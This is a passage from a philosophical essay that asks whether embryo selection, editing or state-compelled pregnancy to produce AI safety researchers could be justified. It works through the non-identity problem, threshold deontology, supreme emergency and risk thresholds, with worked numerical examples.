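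McMahan and Savulescu reply to Sparrow that an act can fail to happen in many ways, and no single alternative is always the right comparison. They imagine a couple who want a child with a genetic disorder, edit several embryos to cause it, and implant the most severely affected one. By Sparrow's reasoning, the edit did not make the child worse off, because without it her parents would have implanted another embryo. McMahan and Savulescu think she can fairly complain, because her parents could have had her without the disorder. Magni (2024) similarly argues in *Is Germline Genome Editing Identity-affecting?* that in He's experiment, some time passed between selecting the embryos and modifying them, during which the doctor could still have decided to leave them alone.

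Cases outside reproduction also show that comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened can give the wrong answer about harm. In an example Douglas and Devolder discuss, Bob punches Frank in the face, but would have set him on fire if he hadn't. Frank is better off than he would otherwise have been, but Bob has surely harmed him. Douglas and Devolder consider three revisions to the definition of harm and find that their criticism survives in some form under each. For example, one revision compares Larry's life with what would have happened if his parents had done nothing to avoid having a diseased child. They might then never have used IVF, in which case Larry would not have existed.

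No agreed definition of harm settles this dispute, but Sparrow's reasoning has a consequence that is hard to accept. On his account, a clinic that botched the editing of its only embryo would have harmed the child, but a clinic that botched ten and implanted the least damaged would have harmed nobody. A clinic should not be able to escape a child's complaint by making spare embryos. Whoever edits an embryo could have left it unedited, and that seems the right comparison for judging a damaging edit. But as Sparrow points out, if an edit can make a particular child better off, then a child whose parents refused a safe and beneficial edit may also have a complaint.

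### Wronging someone without making her worse off

The selected Nora can't use this argument, since she could never have existed without her variants. She can have a complaint only if premise 1 is false, and some philosophers think it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case by Gregory Kavka that shows why. A couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth to a rich man as a slave, in return for $50,000. Without the contract they would have had a different child or none, and the slave's life is still worth living. Premise 1 implies that the couple have not wronged him.

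Hurley and Weinberg (2015) hold that the problem is intractable for anyone who thinks the only relevant reasons are reasons to bring about good outcomes. Three well-known replies to premise 1 appeal instead to rights, consent and what people in a relationship owe one another.

James Woodward, in a 1986 article also called *The Non-Identity Problem*, argues that a right protects a particular interest, so an act can violate it without leaving its holder worse off overall. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves his life but still violates his right to equal treatment. Woodward also thinks it can be wrong to create a person whose rights one will be unable to respect, much as it is wrong to knowingly make a promise one cannot keep.

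Parfit answers such appeals by saying that the child might waive the right. He describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If someone had told him that his mother violated his right to a good start in life, he could have said that he waived it. This answer is incomplete because someone can be glad of an outcome without having agreed to the act that led to it, as the airline passenger may be very glad that he missed his flight. Parfit also accepts that not everyone would waive the right.

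A more basic problem with applying Woodward's argument to Nora is that it is hard to name the right her parents violated. Every embryo carries some raised risks. If children had a right to a genome with no more than a 2% risk of this illness, many ordinary parents who know their family history and have children anyway would violate it. Woodward's argument works better for rights that don't depend on Nora's genes. If the state selected her and later forced her into AI research, it would violate her right to choose her own work, and her gratitude for existing would not excuse this.

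In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin argues that conditions such as pain, disability and illness are harms in themselves, so harming someone need not mean making her worse off than she would have been. Shiffrin thinks it can be permissible to harm someone without her consent to save her from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious man's arm to pull him from the water. She thinks it is much harder to justify harming someone to give her a "pure benefit", one that does not remove or prevent a harm. In her example, a rich man who cannot contact the people of an island drops gold bars on them from a plane, and one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad of the gold, but he has a complaint and a claim to compensation.

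Existence is a pure benefit in this sense, because nobody suffers from not being conceived. Nora's parents therefore imposed the illness on her without her consent and without rescuing her from anything. But all parents expose their children to illness and death in this way, and Shiffrin accepts that this makes procreation morally troubling. If Nora's parents had chosen one of the other nine embryos, the resulting child would have had a 2% chance of the same type of complaint, instead of 6%. Shiffrin's account supports a duty on Nora's parents to care for her and help pay for treatment. It gives much less support to a right against selection in particular, unless it also gives children a right against ordinary conception.

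A milder view also lets a child's suffering count without comparing her life with non-existence. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that the reasons for and against an act depend wholly on what someone could say from particular individuals' points of view. *Embryo selection, gene editing, and the person-affecting principle* (2025) applies this to reproduction by weighing reasons that permit an act against reasons that require us not to do it. Nora's expected suffering could count against creating her, while her expected happiness could make creating her permissible. With a 6% risk and an otherwise good life, creating her seems clearly permissible.

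Rahul Kumar's *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003) starts from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar holds that these principles assign claims to types of people, such as a child who depends on her parents. The parents can fail to meet such a claim before anyone in particular holds it, and once Nora is born, she is the person they failed. Her complaint is about how much regard they showed for their child's interests, so it does not depend on her being worse off.

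On this view, whether Nora has a complaint depends on how her parents decided. If they knew about the 6% risk and reasonably judged that a child with her abilities would still have a good life, they gave her interests proper weight. If they ignored the risk because the world needs AI safety researchers, they treated her interests as secondary to a project that was not hers. The argument from AI risk encourages parents to reason in the second way, so its proponents should worry most about Kumar's account. One objection to the account is that Nora would be demanding that her parents follow a standard that would probably have led them to implant a different embryo, and it is unclear why she should want that.

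### Accepting that no one is wronged

The philosopher David Boonin thinks that philosophers should accept the conclusion of the non-identity problem. His 2014 book *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* examines the proposed grounds for rejecting a premise and finds each harder to believe than the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies this only to lives that are no worse than no life at all, and he holds not only that such acts wrong nobody but also that they are not wrong. Other people can still have complaints if the choice makes things worse for them. He thinks the contrary intuition is a confusion that arises because, in ordinary life, a person who is badly off because of someone's choice has usually been made worse off by it, and we carry that assumption over to unusual cases where it is false.

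The encyclopedia objects that philosophers have kept the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and many still think such choices wrong. Boonin's conclusion is hard to accept for the slave child, but part of what is outrageous in that case happens after the birth, when the parents hand over a boy they could have kept free. That violates his rights on almost any view, and it makes him worse off than he could have been. Nothing similar happens to Nora. Her parents love her and look after her, and her illness comes from the genes without which she would not be Nora, so Boonin's conclusion is not hard to accept in her case. Most courts have likewise rejected claims of "wrongful life", in which a child with a genetic disorder sues over negligent advice to her parents, because the same negligence led to her existence.

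However, an advocate of the argument from AI risk should hesitate before adopting Boonin's whole position. If an act that is worse for no one cannot be wrong, then the fact that future generations would never exist is not in itself a reason against causing extinction. The advocate could still count the deaths of everyone alive at the time, but not the loss of the billions of lives that might have followed.

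### What is left to override

Nora has at most a weak complaint against being selected. On Boonin's view, she has none. On Woodward's, she has one only if she can name a right that her parents violated, and on Shiffrin's, her complaint differs in degree from everyone else's. On Kumar's, she has a real grievance if her parents disregarded her interests, but careful parents can avoid this without giving up selection. So for most selected children, the question of how great a danger must be to override their rights doesn't arise.

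Her parents cannot claim to have made her better off either. McMahan and Savulescu hold that selection is never foreseeably better for the person who develops from the chosen embryo, for the same reason that it is not worse for her. Benson-Tilsen, who hopes that genetic choice can be good for children regardless of AI risk, can say that selected children may have good lives, but not that selection made those children better off.

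The impersonal objection remains. If a hundred couples chose embryos with Nora's variants, about four more children would become severely ill than if the couples had chosen from the other embryos. Parfit thinks this is as bad as if four children who would have existed either way had been made ill. He compares two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women and cure 1,000 children a year. The other would advise women to delay conception, so that 1,000 healthy children would be born each year instead of 1,000 different, disabled ones. He judges the two equally worthwhile. McMahan and Savulescu disagree, because most people think it matters more to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80 than to create someone who will live to 80 instead of someone who would die at 60. They conclude that impersonal reasons count, but less than reasons to make particular people better off.

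On either view, the four extra illnesses are a bad outcome to weigh against other goods, which can include even a modest reduction in the risk of catastrophe. No right of the child has to be overridden first. This does not affect complaints by third parties, such as a woman whom the state pressures into egg retrieval, because those people exist whichever embryo the clinic implants.

Nora's complaint is much stronger if a clinic edited the embryo she came from and raised her risk from 2% to 6%. Her complaint then resembles that of a patient whose doctors exposed her to danger without her consent, and the doctors' defence depends on what she stood to gain. McMahan and Savulescu cite survey methods that put the quality of life with moderately severe cystic fibrosis at about 0.8, where 1 is normal, meaning people would accept up to a 20% chance of death for a cure. A healthy embryo has no disease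 to cure, and few people would accept nearly as much risk for some extra IQ points. If the clinic imposes more risk than Nora's own expected benefit could justify, it imposes the excess for the sake of other people, and the threat of an AI catastrophe would have to justify that excess.

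## When a right may give way to prevent a catastrophe

Premise 4 of the argument from AI risk says that rights, including a woman's right to refuse pregnancy, give way to a large enough danger. The premise is easiest to judge when the facts are not in doubt. So suppose that a disaster will certainly happen unless someone infringes a right, and certainly won't happen if they do. (Disasters that are only possible raise further problems.)

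### Absolutism

An absolutist holds that some constraints apply whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this the Kantian response to disaster, because Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider violating such a constraint to avert a disaster, which the encyclopedia treats as an impatient statement of Kant's position.

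A better defence of absolutism starts from the fact that people are separate. Suppose a state forces one woman to bear a child to spare a thousand others the same treatment. She suffers one wrong, and no one person would suffer all of the other thousand, so an absolutist can deny that they amount to something worse. But if wrongs to different people do not add up, it is hard to see why harms should. If harms do not add up either, neither five deaths nor the death of everyone alive would be worse than one death. Few deontologists (philosophers who believe in constraints) accept this.

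In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian Robert Nozick argued that people's rights are "side constraints" on what anyone may do to them, however good the aim. But in a footnote he left open whether these constraints are absolute or whether one may break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from the claim that constraints hold "to some extent" to the claim that they hold "entirely". It is easy to make the same slide in the dispute over enhancement. Showing that forced pregnancy infringes a right answers premise 4 only if one also defends the view that the right has no exceptions.

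### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The main alternative to absolutism comes from the American legal philosopher Michael Moore. Moore (1989), in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, examined an Israeli commission's defence of the security service's methods of interrogating terrorist suspects. He called himself a "threshold deontologist". Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, explains that on this view one may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory if it would save enough people.

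Moore compared the threshold to the top of a dam, since water can rise a long way before any spills over. Threshold deontologists usually set the level high. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes Thomas Nagel's suggestion of fifty lives as the threshold for killing an innocent person. Moore thought that almost no real interrogator would face a disaster great enough to justify torturing an innocent person.

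A fixed threshold is the same for every wrong, while a sliding threshold rises with the gravity of the wrong, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. If *H* is the harm an act prevents and *w* is how wrong the act is, a fixed threshold permits the act when *H* > *T*, and a sliding threshold permits it when *H* > *T*(*w*), where *T*(*w*) grows with *w*.

Suppose a hundred people will die next year unless doctors can treat them with umbilical cord blood from a baby with a rare gene variant. (Collecting the blood does not hurt the baby.) Clara is about to have an embryo implanted, and only one of her ten embryos has the variant. She would prefer a different one, but the clinic refuses to implant any other, and she reluctantly agrees because she wants a child. This is an unwelcome genetic choice. Now change the story so that Clara no longer wants a child, and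 the state forces her to carry the embryo. Say that the sliding threshold is two lives for the first act and a thousand for the second. (These figures are invented.)

When a hundred lives are at stake, the sliding scale lets the clinic refuse Clara the embryo she prefers but forbids the state to force her to give birth. No fixed threshold can do both. A threshold of fifty lives would let the state force her to give birth, but a threshold high enough to prevent that, such as a thousand, would require the clinic to let a hundred people die so that she could have the embryo she preferred.

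A large enough disaster exceeds the thresholds for both acts on the sliding scale. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, far more than either threshold. Even if preventing it took ten thousand forced pregnancies, and their thresholds simply added up, the combined threshold would be ten million lives, or one eight-hundredth of the world's population. A threshold deontologist who grants that extinction is certain, and that only compulsion would prevent it, will therefore find it hard to object to compulsion. She could raise the threshold above eight billion lives, but then she would be an absolutist in practice.

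According to the encyclopedia, it is equally plausible that a person's freedom to put her own plans first has a threshold and gives way when enough is at stake. Clara may then have a duty to choose the embryo with the variant. It doesn't follow that anyone may force her to, because forcing her is a separate act with a higher threshold.

### Is the threshold arbitrary?

Cook sets out an argument by the philosopher Anthony Ellis that any threshold at which saving lives justifies murder is arbitrary. Ellis imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane with 400 people aboard unless someone murders an innocent person. A threshold deontologist thinks it would be wrong to murder one person to save one but right to murder one to save 400, so the murder must become right at some number in between. Ellis argues that she can't justify any particular number because there is no common scale for weighing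 the two considerations. Murder is wrong in itself, whereas the reason to save the passengers comes from a goal.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. The constraint against killing is more stringent until the threshold is crossed, when the duty to avert the disaster becomes more stringent. This explains why there should be a threshold, but not where it lies.

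Cook answers the second question by appealing to common moral intuition. He replaces the single point with a range. The murder might be forbidden below Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory beyond Act 100. The range begins where people, on average, become unsure in their considered judgments, and it ends where they become sure again. In principle, researchers could find both points by asking people about many hypothetical cases. Alexander objects that even if nearly everyone's intuition favoured 56 lives, he would want to know why their intuition should settle the matter. Cook replies that the theory only aims to systematise common-sense morality, so it needs no deeper explanation.

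That aim is too modest for a dispute about what a state may do to its citizens. Cook sets aside the intuitions of absolutists and consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, as contrary to common sense. He also lets the threshold vary between cultures and doubts that any culture has the correct one. A majority could then set the threshold for forced pregnancy at a level that most of the women who might face it reject. Cook allows that people can revise their judgments after reflection and argument, but a right that protects individuals from the majority should not depend on the majority's average opinion.

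Even so, the arbitrariness objection proves less than Ellis thinks. Nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but some men are clearly tall. Similarly, if Act 1 is clearly wrong and Act 400 is clearly right, they remain so even if we can't find the boundary between them. Not knowing where the boundary lies matters for disasters close to it, but a disaster in which extinction is certain is far from it.

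### Adding one more person to the danger

Alexander also describes cases in which a precise threshold has strange results. Suppose that at least 100 lives must be at stake to justify torturing an innocent person. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb, and will reveal where they are only if the police torture his innocent mother. With only 99 lives at stake, the police may not torture her. But a man in a wheelchair is close enough to the bomb to risk injury, though not death. The police trick him into moving closer, which raises the number of lives at stake to 100, and then torture the mother. The terrorist gives in and everyone survives, including the man in the wheelchair, who may even be better off than if the police had left him alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, pulling one more person into danger makes it permissible to kill an innocent person, rather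 than torture one.

Cook replies that luring the man was wrong because the police used him as a means to make the torture permissible. 100 lives only just justify the torture, so they cannot also justify the luring, though a million lives could justify both. But Cook concedes that once the man is beside the bomb, the police may torture the mother, even though she lost her protection through their wrongdoing.

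A government would be in a similar position if it could stop a dangerous AI project but let the project grow until the threat was large enough to justify compelling women to bear gifted children. Under Cook's reply, the government is wrong to let the danger grow, but the women do not get their right back. The women's better defence is that the government can still stop the project, so compelling them is not the only way to avert the disaster.

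In another of Alexander's cases, there are 100 hostages in different places, and the terrorist reveals the location of one. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook answers that they should continue, because the torture is a single process justified by its whole result. He accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. An enhancement programme would also be a single process, but a much slower one. If Cook is right, whether the first forced pregnancies were permissible would depend on what the children achieved decades later.

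### From a sliding scale to weighted consequentialism

Citing 1982 work by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, the encyclopedia also raises the worry that the sliding version may be equivalent to a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. The two theories would then permit the same acts in every case.

The condition *H* > *T*(*w*) is the same as *H* − *T*(*w*) > 0, so a government can get the same answers by counting its own wrongdoing as a loss of *T*(*w*) lives and acting only if the total is positive. Forcing Clara to give birth counts as a loss of 1,000 lives. If it saves 100 people, the total is −900 and the government must not do it. If it saves 5,000, the total is +4,000 and the government may do it. The government counts this extra loss only for its own wrongdoing, so it may not force one pregnancy to stop another state from forcing two.

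Someone who believes in rights may find this alarming, because every right now gives way when enough lives are at stake, and an advocate can always predict a disaster large enough to override it. But the threshold can be high. Cook notes that on Nagel's figure the constraint against killing one person weighs as much as fifty lives, which is hardly an even compromise with consequentialism. His own version also differs from Sen's equivalent in two ways. First, within the range, a person may refuse to infringe the right, whereas a consequentialist would have to act as soon as the total became positive. Second, Cook thinks an infringement beyond the threshold is still wrong to some degree, which affects what the agent owes afterwards.

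### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer sets a stricter test, which a disaster cannot pass by size alone. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he argues, hesitantly, that Britain's deliberate bombing of civilians in German cities during the Second World War was justified while Britain faced a "supreme emergency". Sandin (2008) sets out Walzer's two conditions in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*. The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". In a later essay, Walzer describes a supreme emergency as a danger to a community's deepest values and collective survival.

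*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends the exemption as "tightly cabined". *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) rejects it. Bellamy thinks leaders always have morally better alternatives, which are often better strategy too. They can attack military targets with great force and accept a higher risk to nearby civilians, as long as they do not aim at the civilians. A state that compels pregnancy has no equivalent option, because the pregnancy is its means of producing the researcher, not a side effect. Its alternatives would have to be different policies.

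Walzer had enemies in mind, but an AI catastrophe might come from developers who intend no harm. Sandin asks whether Walzer's doctrine covers disasters without an enemy. In his example, farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks are unknowingly breeding a deadly flu virus. There is no time to educate them, and their neighbours face near-eradication unless someone isolates the farmers or forces dangerous drugs on them. Sandin concludes that a version of the doctrine applies, since a virus can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible, because it could let a small community save itself by measures that kill far more people, as long as the deaths were too scattered to destroy another community.

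That objection loses its force if the danger is human extinction, because then there is no larger group to sacrifice for a smaller one. Walzer treats the destruction of humanity as worse than the loss of any community. But the women whom a state would force to bear children are bystanders to the danger from AI, whereas the farmers, though innocent, are the source of the virus, and the German civilians belonged to the enemy's side. Using these women is therefore harder to justify than the harm in either Walzer's or Sandin's case. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* asks whether our enemies could use the doctrine too. If a government may compel pregnancies to prevent an AI catastrophe, another may claim the same power because it fears a falling birth rate will end its nation.

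Imminence is the harder condition for the argument from AI risk to meet. A child conceived today could hardly do serious research before the late 2040s, so she could not help prevent a catastrophe that comes within a few years. She might help prevent one that is forty years away, but that catastrophe is not imminent, and there is time to try other things first.

One can reply that imminence should apply to the last chance to act, not to the disaster itself. If astronomers knew that an asteroid would hit the Earth in forty years and that only a rocket launched this year could deflect it, the emergency would be now. If AI were like this, a danger decades away could qualify. But anyone making this argument would have to show that nothing done in the next forty years could work in place of enhancing this year's pregnancies. Benson-Tilsen's guess of one percentage point for a ten-year delay implies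 that waiting would be worse, but not that it would be too late. If the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want first held, it would remove the deadline.

### What an override leaves behind

A right still has moral force after it gives way. On one reading of what philosophers call prima facie duties, an agent whose duties conflict should follow the weightier one, but must still apologise or compensate for breaching the other. Similarly, Cook says that someone who tortures one innocent person to save a whole city from torture does the right thing overall but owes the victim amends. Walzer takes a harsher view, quoted by Sandin, that overriding a constraint "leaves guilt behind", so a leader may have to do wrong and still deserve criticism for it.

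What the agent owes should depend on the infringement. The clinic that refused Clara her preferred embryo owes her an explanation and an apology, and perhaps free treatment if she wants another child. A state that forced her to give birth would owe her far more, including medical care for as long as she needs it, substantial compensation and the choice of whether to raise the child. Some of the harm may be impossible to repair, which is a reason to set a high threshold for forced pregnancy.

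The state would also owe the people it created care, education and an honest account of why it wanted them born, even if they have little complaint about being selected. The danger that justified the pregnancies does not automatically justify conscripting the children into AI research. In another of Alexander's cases, the police torture two of the terrorist's relatives to save 100 hostages, although saving 100 lives justifies torturing only one. Cook agrees that the police act wrongly, so each further infringement needs its own justification. The state could leave the children free to refuse, but then it could not be certain, when it forced the pregnancies, that doing so would prevent the disaster.

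## How a threshold works when the catastrophe is only possible

Thresholds are easiest to apply when everyone knows that a disaster is coming and what will stop it. A government that acts on the argument from AI risk knows neither, and may not even be sure that it is infringing a right. Take a state that pays a large bonus to women who carry the embryo with the highest intelligence score, in the hope that some of the children will grow up to prevent an AI catastrophe. It faces three uncertainties:

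1. Does the bonus infringe a right? A woman who accepts may have been free to refuse, or may have needed the money too badly.
2. Will a catastrophe come if the state does nothing?
3. If so, would the children prevent it?

Most philosophical work on rights and risk concerns whether an act infringes a right. The argument from AI risk depends mainly on whether a catastrophe is coming and whether enhancement would prevent it, but proposals from that work also suggest ways to handle these questions.

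### When it is unclear whether an act infringes a right

An absolutist cannot forbid every act that might infringe a right, because almost any act might. Even driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian. She also cannot forbid only the acts that are certain to infringe a right, because hardly anything is certain. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers the remaining option, a probability cut-off. For example, an act with more than a 10% chance of infringing a right might be forbidden whatever its benefits, while good enough results could justify an act below that level. But any particular figure looks arbitrary, and cut-offs give strange results when risks are combined.

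Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated the second problem with a case called Two Skiers, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. You believe that you should shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot an innocent one, who doesn't know what he is doing. Suppose the cut-off is a 10% chance of shooting someone innocent, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, but you may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Judging each shot separately doesn't help, because a good enough marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet, and the number of bullets should not matter.

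The bonus programme has the same structure. Suppose there is a 5% chance, for each woman who accepts, that she was unable to refuse. It is permissible for the state to pay any one of them, but after three women the chance that it has pressured at least one is 14%. After a thousand, it has almost certainly pressured someone, and the expected number is about fifty.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that rights belong to individuals, so the cut-off should apply to each person's risk. No woman in the programme has more than a 5% chance of being wronged, so the programme passes. This view would also explain why a state may run criminal courts even though they will convict some innocent people.

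Huemer objects to this kind of threshold by imagining a soldier who can end a just war in three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are non-combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If an act is ruled out only when someone's chance of being an innocent victim exceeds 10%, then only shooting the brother is ruled out, although it is plainly the least bad option.

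A government could exploit the same gap. Suppose it secretly programmed fertility clinics' computers to give one patient in twenty, at random, the highest-scoring embryo instead of the one she had chosen. Each patient would face only a 5% risk, but among 10,000 patients the government would infringe the rights of about 500. A cut-off for each person's risk therefore needs a further limit on the total number of infringements.

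### Can the cut-off be derived?

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a cut-off from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both give a 50% chance of winning at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have to choose a dominated option.

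In Tarsney's main example, a man wants to go to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Assume that keeping a promise matters more than any ordinary pleasure. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are:

1. He promised, and he paints.
2. He didn't promise, and he enjoys the game.
3. He didn't promise, and he paints anyway.
4. He promised, and he goes to the game.

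If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting has a 50% chance of the best outcome and otherwise leads to the third-best, while the game has a 50% chance of the second-best and otherwise leads to the worst. Painting dominates because, for each outcome, it is at least as likely as the game to lead to that outcome or a better one. If the chance that he promised is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of an outcome at least as good as the second-best, compared with 49% for painting. The cut-off is therefore 50%. It falls to 40% if his team has a one-in-three chance of losing and he would rather paint than watch it lose.

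Tarsney admits that a 50% threshold is far too lax for grave wrongs, since a judge should not punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He offers it as a minimum requirement that other principles may add to. His answer to Two Skiers is that you make two separate choices, even if you carry them out with one bullet. But if you could only shoot both skiers or neither, you would face a single choice with a risk above the threshold. So whether you may fire the same bullet at the same two people depends on whether you could have shot them separately, which Tarsney accepts is very counterintuitive.

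The derivation also requires the duty to outweigh everything else at stake. This is reasonable for a promise and a game, but a threshold deontologist denies it when the alternative is extinction. Tarsney's argument implies that a doctor should not treat a woman who was more likely than not coerced, as long as nothing enormous depends on the treatment, but it cannot settle premise 4.

### Risk as a change in the kind of act

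Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks that deontologists should stop looking for a formula. He rejects what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on values multiplied by probabilities. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to maximize some good. But rules such as "do not kill" are about kinds of act, and on Tenenbaum's view risk changes which kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering him and exposing him to a trivial risk are different acts with different rules.

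Whether an act counts as endangering someone does not always depend on how likely it is to kill them. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a man might be more likely to die as his passenger than if Tenenbaum fired at him from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting would count as endangering the man.

Tenenbaum also rejects the answer that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch give. He imagines that driving to a shop would release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only one in seven billion, but it would be wrong for him to make the trip to buy running shoes. He concludes that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. For example, an office worker may occasionally take his dog in the lift, even though one unknown colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous if the lift got stuck. If he becomes the lift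 operator and brings the dog every day, he can no longer call an accident a tragic coincidence.

This fits the bonus programme well. Paying one woman is a different act from running a national scheme, and ministers who expect to pressure fifty women in every thousand could not excuse the result as bad luck. But Tenenbaum's sample rules allow a person to endanger someone's life only for "a very significant good", and they don't specify how likely that good must be. A government needs to know this when deciding whether to infringe rights for a small chance of preventing extinction.

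### Constraints as large or bounded losses

Huemer proposes that if an infringement certain to occur counts as a loss of *W*, one with probability *p* counts as a loss of *p* × *W*. If it takes 1,000 lives to justify a killing, a 1% chance of killing counts as a loss of ten lives. This avoids the problem of combined risks, because two equal risks count for twice as much as one.

Absolutists could give infinite weight to wrongdoing, but they would then have to minimise its probability at any cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another method, which puts an upper bound on the value of saving lives. Each additional life adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing. But a person may run a risk of up to 10% of killing someone if enough lives are at stake,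 because 10% of 1,000 is 100. (Bounded values have awkward consequences of their own, especially for small probabilities.)

### The break-even risk reduction

The same multiplication can handle uncertainty about both the catastrophe and the remedy. Let *c* be the probability of catastrophe if the state does nothing, and *s* the share of those catastrophes that a programme would prevent. If the programme causes no catastrophes itself, the risk reduction is *c* × *s*. For example, if *c* is 10% and the programme would prevent one catastrophe in a thousand, it lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points, from 10% to 9.99%. Multiplication gives the same reduction for a programme that was sure to prevent a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01%.

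Now keep the invented threshold of 1,000 lives for an infringement such as Clara's forced pregnancy, and suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. For *k* infringements, the break-even risk reduction is:

break-even = *k* × 1,000 / 8,000,000,000

| Infringements | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000125 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 1.25 |
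| 1,000,000 | 12.5 |
| 8,000,000 | 100 |

With a threshold of 1,000 lives per forced pregnancy, the state would need to reduce the risk of extinction by only one in eight million to justify forcing a single pregnancy. Nobody can estimate the effect of one gifted child that precisely, or even be sure that she would lower the risk rather than raise it. The threshold therefore gives one woman very little protection against an official with a speculative argument about extinction. It protects people much better against a large programme. To force 100,000 pregnancies, the state would need good reason to expect a reduction of 1.25 percentage points, and above eight million pregnancies, even certainty of preventing extinction would not be enough.

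These figures depend on adding infringements together. A defender of rights may deny that they add up, because no single woman suffers more than one forced pregnancy. But if the state then compares each woman's pregnancy with the benefit of the whole programme, forcing 100,000 women needs no greater risk reduction than forcing one, so a principle meant to respect individuals would make mass compulsion easier to justify. The state could instead compare each pregnancy with its own contribution to reducing the risk. If the contributions are equal, each must lower the risk by one in eight million, which again adds up to 1.25 percentage points for all 100,000.

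The result changes if benefits to different people don't add up either. Suppose the whole programme lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Any one other person's chance of dying in the catastrophe then falls by one in ten thousand, and Clara's forced pregnancy has to be weighed against that gain alone. No stranger could reasonably demand that she bear a child for this. According to the encyclopedia, contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects in advance or what eventually happens to them. Those who look at what happens could compare her pregnancy with another person's life if the programme turned out to prevent the catastrophe. That gives the state a better case, but only in an outcome it has little reason to expect.

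A bound on the value of saving lives also protects rights much more strongly. With the encyclopedia's figures, a risk reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth at most 0.01% of 100, or 0.01. That could justify a certain wrong only if the wrong were less than one hundred-thousandth as bad as killing someone. It could justify at most a 1 in 100,000 risk of killing one person, and nobody could promise that level of safety for germline editing today. Without the bound, the same reduction is worth 800,000 lives, enough to justify 800 certain killings at 1,000 lives each. So a threshold deontologist has to specify both how many lives justify an infringement and whether the value of saving lives keeps growing beyond that number.

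### Discount the disaster or require a minimum probability?

A threshold such as "1,000 lives" can also have two meanings when the disaster is uncertain. On one reading, the state multiplies the number of lives by a probability and checks whether the result exceeds the threshold. On the other, it first checks whether the probability reaches a minimum, and considers the size of the disaster only if it does. The table applies both readings to a catastrophe with a 10% probability and a programme that lowers that probability by 0.01 percentage points, using an illustrative minimum of 1% for the second reading.

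| Reading | Lives that count | Infringements allowed at 1,000 lives each |
|---|---|---|
| Discount by the risk reduction (0.01%) | 800,000 | 800 |
| Discount by the probability of catastrophe (10%) | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Require a 1% probability of catastrophe, then count everyone | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Require a 1% risk reduction, then count everyone | None | None |

On the same facts, the number of permitted infringements ranges from zero to eight million. Two of the rows mistakenly use the probability of catastrophe instead of the risk reduction. If extinction were certain and a programme of forced pregnancies would do nothing to stop it, discounting by the probability of catastrophe would still count eight billion lives in the programme's favour.

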